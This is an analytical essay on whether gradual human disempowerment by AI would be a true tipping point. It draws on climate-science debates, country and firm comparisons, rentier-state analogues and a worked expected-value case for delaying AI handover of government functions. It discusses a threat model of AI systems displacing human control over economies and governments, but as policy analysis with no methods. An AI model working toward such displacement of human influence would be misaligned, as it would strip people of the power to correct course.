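An intelligence explosion would be self-reinforcing by definition. It might also be irreversible, because discoveries are hard to undo. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis includes self-reinforcing steps and a prediction of irreversibility, but no claim about whether society has a second stable state. Self-reinforcement, irreversibility and a second stable state are separate properties, so evidence for one should not count as evidence for the others.

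### One world and one history

Anyone who claims a second stable state for civilization has only one history to observe. This *single-realization problem* rests on several premises, each of which makes at least one of the four conclusive tests harder to apply.

| Premise | Test it blocks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There is one world | Divergence | It cannot start with both high and low human influence |
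| There is no replicate | Random divergence | Nobody can see whether chance would lead an identical world elsewhere |
| There is no control | Non-recovery | After a shock, nobody can see what would have happened without it |
| The driver does not hold still | Non-recovery and discontinuity | AI changes before society has time to settle |
| There is no return path | Discontinuity | AI is unlikely to become as weak and expensive as it once was |

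A full turnover would take about a century, until everyone alive today had died. AI can change a great deal in a year.

An experiment without replicates can still be informative. Researchers learned a lot from a single cull in Lake Takvatn, but they had a neighbouring lake for comparison, and conditions stayed similar enough for 15 years.

#### Countries, firms and professions

Countries could serve as partial replicates, and those that adopt AI late could serve as partial controls. But they trade with one another, use the same AI systems and copy one another's policies. If the outcomes of n countries all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as informative as that of

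n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent countries. With 200 countries, that is about 10 if ρ is 0.1, and only 2 if ρ is 0.5.

Jedlička expects political regimes to diverge and adopt AI at different speeds. Such divergence would be useful evidence, but it would not pass the divergence test, because the countries would also differ in wealth, law and politics. Firms within one country and industry are easier to match, and experimenters can keep the driver constant by giving them all the same fixed version of the AI tools.

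A firm can also recover in ways that a civilization could not. If it automates too much, it can hire people who learned their skills elsewhere. On the shores of Maine, the original community grew back in one-metre clearings, while a different one took over larger clearings. A firm that recovers may be like a small clearing, so its recovery would be weak evidence that a world in which every firm had automated could recover too.

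#### Historical analogues

History includes some cases in which conditions reversed. Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-funded government to a *rentier state*, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and depends less on taxing its citizens. Oil revenue can rise and fall, so researchers could check whether citizens regain influence at the same revenue level at which they lost it. They would have to allow for slow responses, because by Kulveit and colleagues' account, investment in education in South Korea and Taiwan helped bring about democracy only after two generations. Even an oil state needs human police and soldiers, so its history does not cover the conditions that matter most to the claim.

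Having more cases to compare does not always settle a social tipping claim, because the threshold and the mechanism can both vary. In the 1950s the political scientist Morton Grodzins described "white flight" from American neighbourhoods, in which white residents left once the share of Black residents passed a perceived threshold. According to Krueger and colleagues, early studies found no universal threshold, while later ones found thresholds that differed between cities and were associated with racial attitudes. Between 1970 and 2010, the link with attitudes weakened and access to housing elsewhere became more important.

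#### Measuring the feedbacks separately

Researchers could also measure each link in a feedback loop and combine the results in a model. This requires no second world for comparison, but small errors multiply. Suppose a loop has three links, each with a gain between 0.9 and 1.3. The loop's gain could then be anywhere from 0.73 to 2.2, so researchers could not tell whether a change dies out or keeps growing.

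Even a single link can be hard to measure. METR (2026) says it is very difficult to run an experiment that accurately estimates how much AI speeds up researchers. It cites self-reported speedups of around fourfold for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model and around twofold in its own research, and adds that both sources urge caution about these estimates. Models must also include negative feedbacks. A model that leaves out resistance can predict a runaway loss of influence even if everything else in it is measured accurately.

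### How climate science handles one Earth

Climate scientists also have a single Earth, no control to compare it with, and a driver that keeps changing. But they can look for abrupt shifts in ice and sediment records from before humans affected the climate, and they can run a simulated Earth many times. *'Tipping points' confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* (Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025) cites a model in which the Atlantic circulation collapsed in some runs but not in others, even though greenhouse gases followed the same path. This resembles the test for random divergence, done on a model instead of the ocean.

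Scientists can also measure individual feedbacks. Abrams and colleagues report that 1 °C of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, which adds another 0.3 to 0.5 °C of regional warming. If each further degree of warming has the same effect, the initial 1 °C grows to a total of 1.4 to 2 °C. The feedback is substantial, but it would not cause runaway warming by itself.

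These methods still leave wide uncertainty. Kopp and colleagues cite a review that put the threshold for collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation between 1.4 and 8 °C of global warming, with low confidence. Researchers still dispute the forecast of when it will collapse.

The methods are weaker when applied to civilization. As Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge, every past society relied on people, so history contains no example of the state they fear. Social models also have no counterpart to the conservation of energy. People, unlike oceans, also respond to forecasts. Jedlička gives the example of a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. A warning about disempowerment could instead help prevent it, if the warning led people to resist.

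Tests of components are more promising, because experimenters can already run them on firms and groups of AI agents. But they have to choose the components carefully. If the main feedback runs from company profits through lobbying to government policy, separate studies of companies and governments could miss it.

### Is "tipping point" a misleading metaphor?

Kopp and colleagues argue that the term "tipping point" misleads even in climate science. Ice sheet loss is irreversible and self-amplifying but not abrupt on a human timescale, and the loss of Arctic summer sea ice seems to be neither irreversible nor self-amplifying. The word "point" also implies a single threshold, whereas identical conditions led to different outcomes in the Atlantic simulations. In societies, apparently abrupt changes often have causes going back decades, and observers can judge irreversibility only in retrospect.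 Calling such changes tipping points can make them seem inevitable. Kopp and colleagues want researchers to specify whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying.

The climate scientist Tim Lenton replied in an email to Grist that tipping points "are real and are well established" in climate and social systems, and that readers of the critique could wrongly conclude that they don't exist. Abrams and colleagues, who include Lenton, answer the charge of vagueness by requiring three properties: self-reinforcing feedback, a threshold and persistence. If one is weak or missing, they call the change an important transition rather than a tipping point in the strict sense. This answers the charge well, but it doesn't show that any particular social change has the three properties.

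Definitions of a tipping point still differ on whether it requires a second stable state. An earlier definition by Lenton and others, which Fang and colleagues quote, requires only that a small change in the driver beyond a critical value has a large effect within a certain time. A report by Global Tipping Points requires self-propelling change to an alternative stable state. An intelligence explosion could meet the earlier definition but not the later one. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2025), in *Regime shifts and transformations in social-ecological systems*, note that terms with precise mathematical meanings sometimes become metaphors in later work, and that critics miss comparative case studies showing when the framework fails.

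Krueger and colleagues propose asking whether a claimed tipping point is real, measurable and steerable, and for whom. For gradual disempowerment, the proposed feedbacks are plausible, but nobody has shown that they are strong enough to produce a tipping point. Some of the system's state can be measured. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

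Society might still be able to change course after crossing a threshold, because a system can cross one briefly without tipping. Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox (2025) apply this idea to the climate in *Climate tipping is not instantaneous*. Hastings and colleagues apply it to coral reefs, which quick action could rescue even after they have started to tip. If institutions change slowly, people might have years to reverse course, but only if they kept the power to do so.

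It matters who is affected, because an average can hide a loss of influence. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people grow richer while losing control over the economy. Owners of AI companies could gain influence for a time while most others lose it.

### Caution without a test

A claim that nobody can test in advance may still justify caution. Kopp and colleagues distinguish outcomes of unknown likelihood from outcomes known to be unlikely, and recommend preparing for the first kind if their impact would be high. The case for preparing depends on how large the loss could be, what precaution would cost, whether the loss could be undone, and what people could learn by waiting.

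Suppose a government can hand an important function over to AI now. There is an 80% chance that this goes well and the government gains 10, and a 20% chance that it goes badly and the government permanently loses 30. The expected value is 2, so acting now is better than never acting. But if the government could find out which outcome to expect by waiting a year, and would lose 1 by waiting, the expected value of waiting would be 7.

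The government does not need to know the probability precisely, because with these payoffs waiting is better than acting now whenever the chance of a bad outcome is above 1 in 30. If it could undo a bad outcome for a total loss of 3, acting now would be worth 7.4 and waiting would no longer be better. Waiting would also be pointless if the government learned nothing during the year. The calculation depends on irreversibility and does not assume a second stable state.

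This reasoning could justify blocking almost anything if an imagined catastrophe were enough. People who call for caution therefore need evidence for each step of the mechanism, even if they cannot test the whole. They also have to count the losses from delay, some of them permanent, such as the deaths of patients whom a new treatment would have saved. And if one country waits while others go ahead, it may suffer those losses without preventing the catastrophe.

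Rocha and colleagues recommend *adaptive management* under uncertainty, in which managers monitor a system, experiment and revise their decisions. Fishery managers do this when they update catch limits with new data. The approach works only while managers can still correct their mistakes. A government that adopts AI could preserve that ability by keeping some offices staffed with people who can do the work without it. Researchers could also use those offices as a comparison group.
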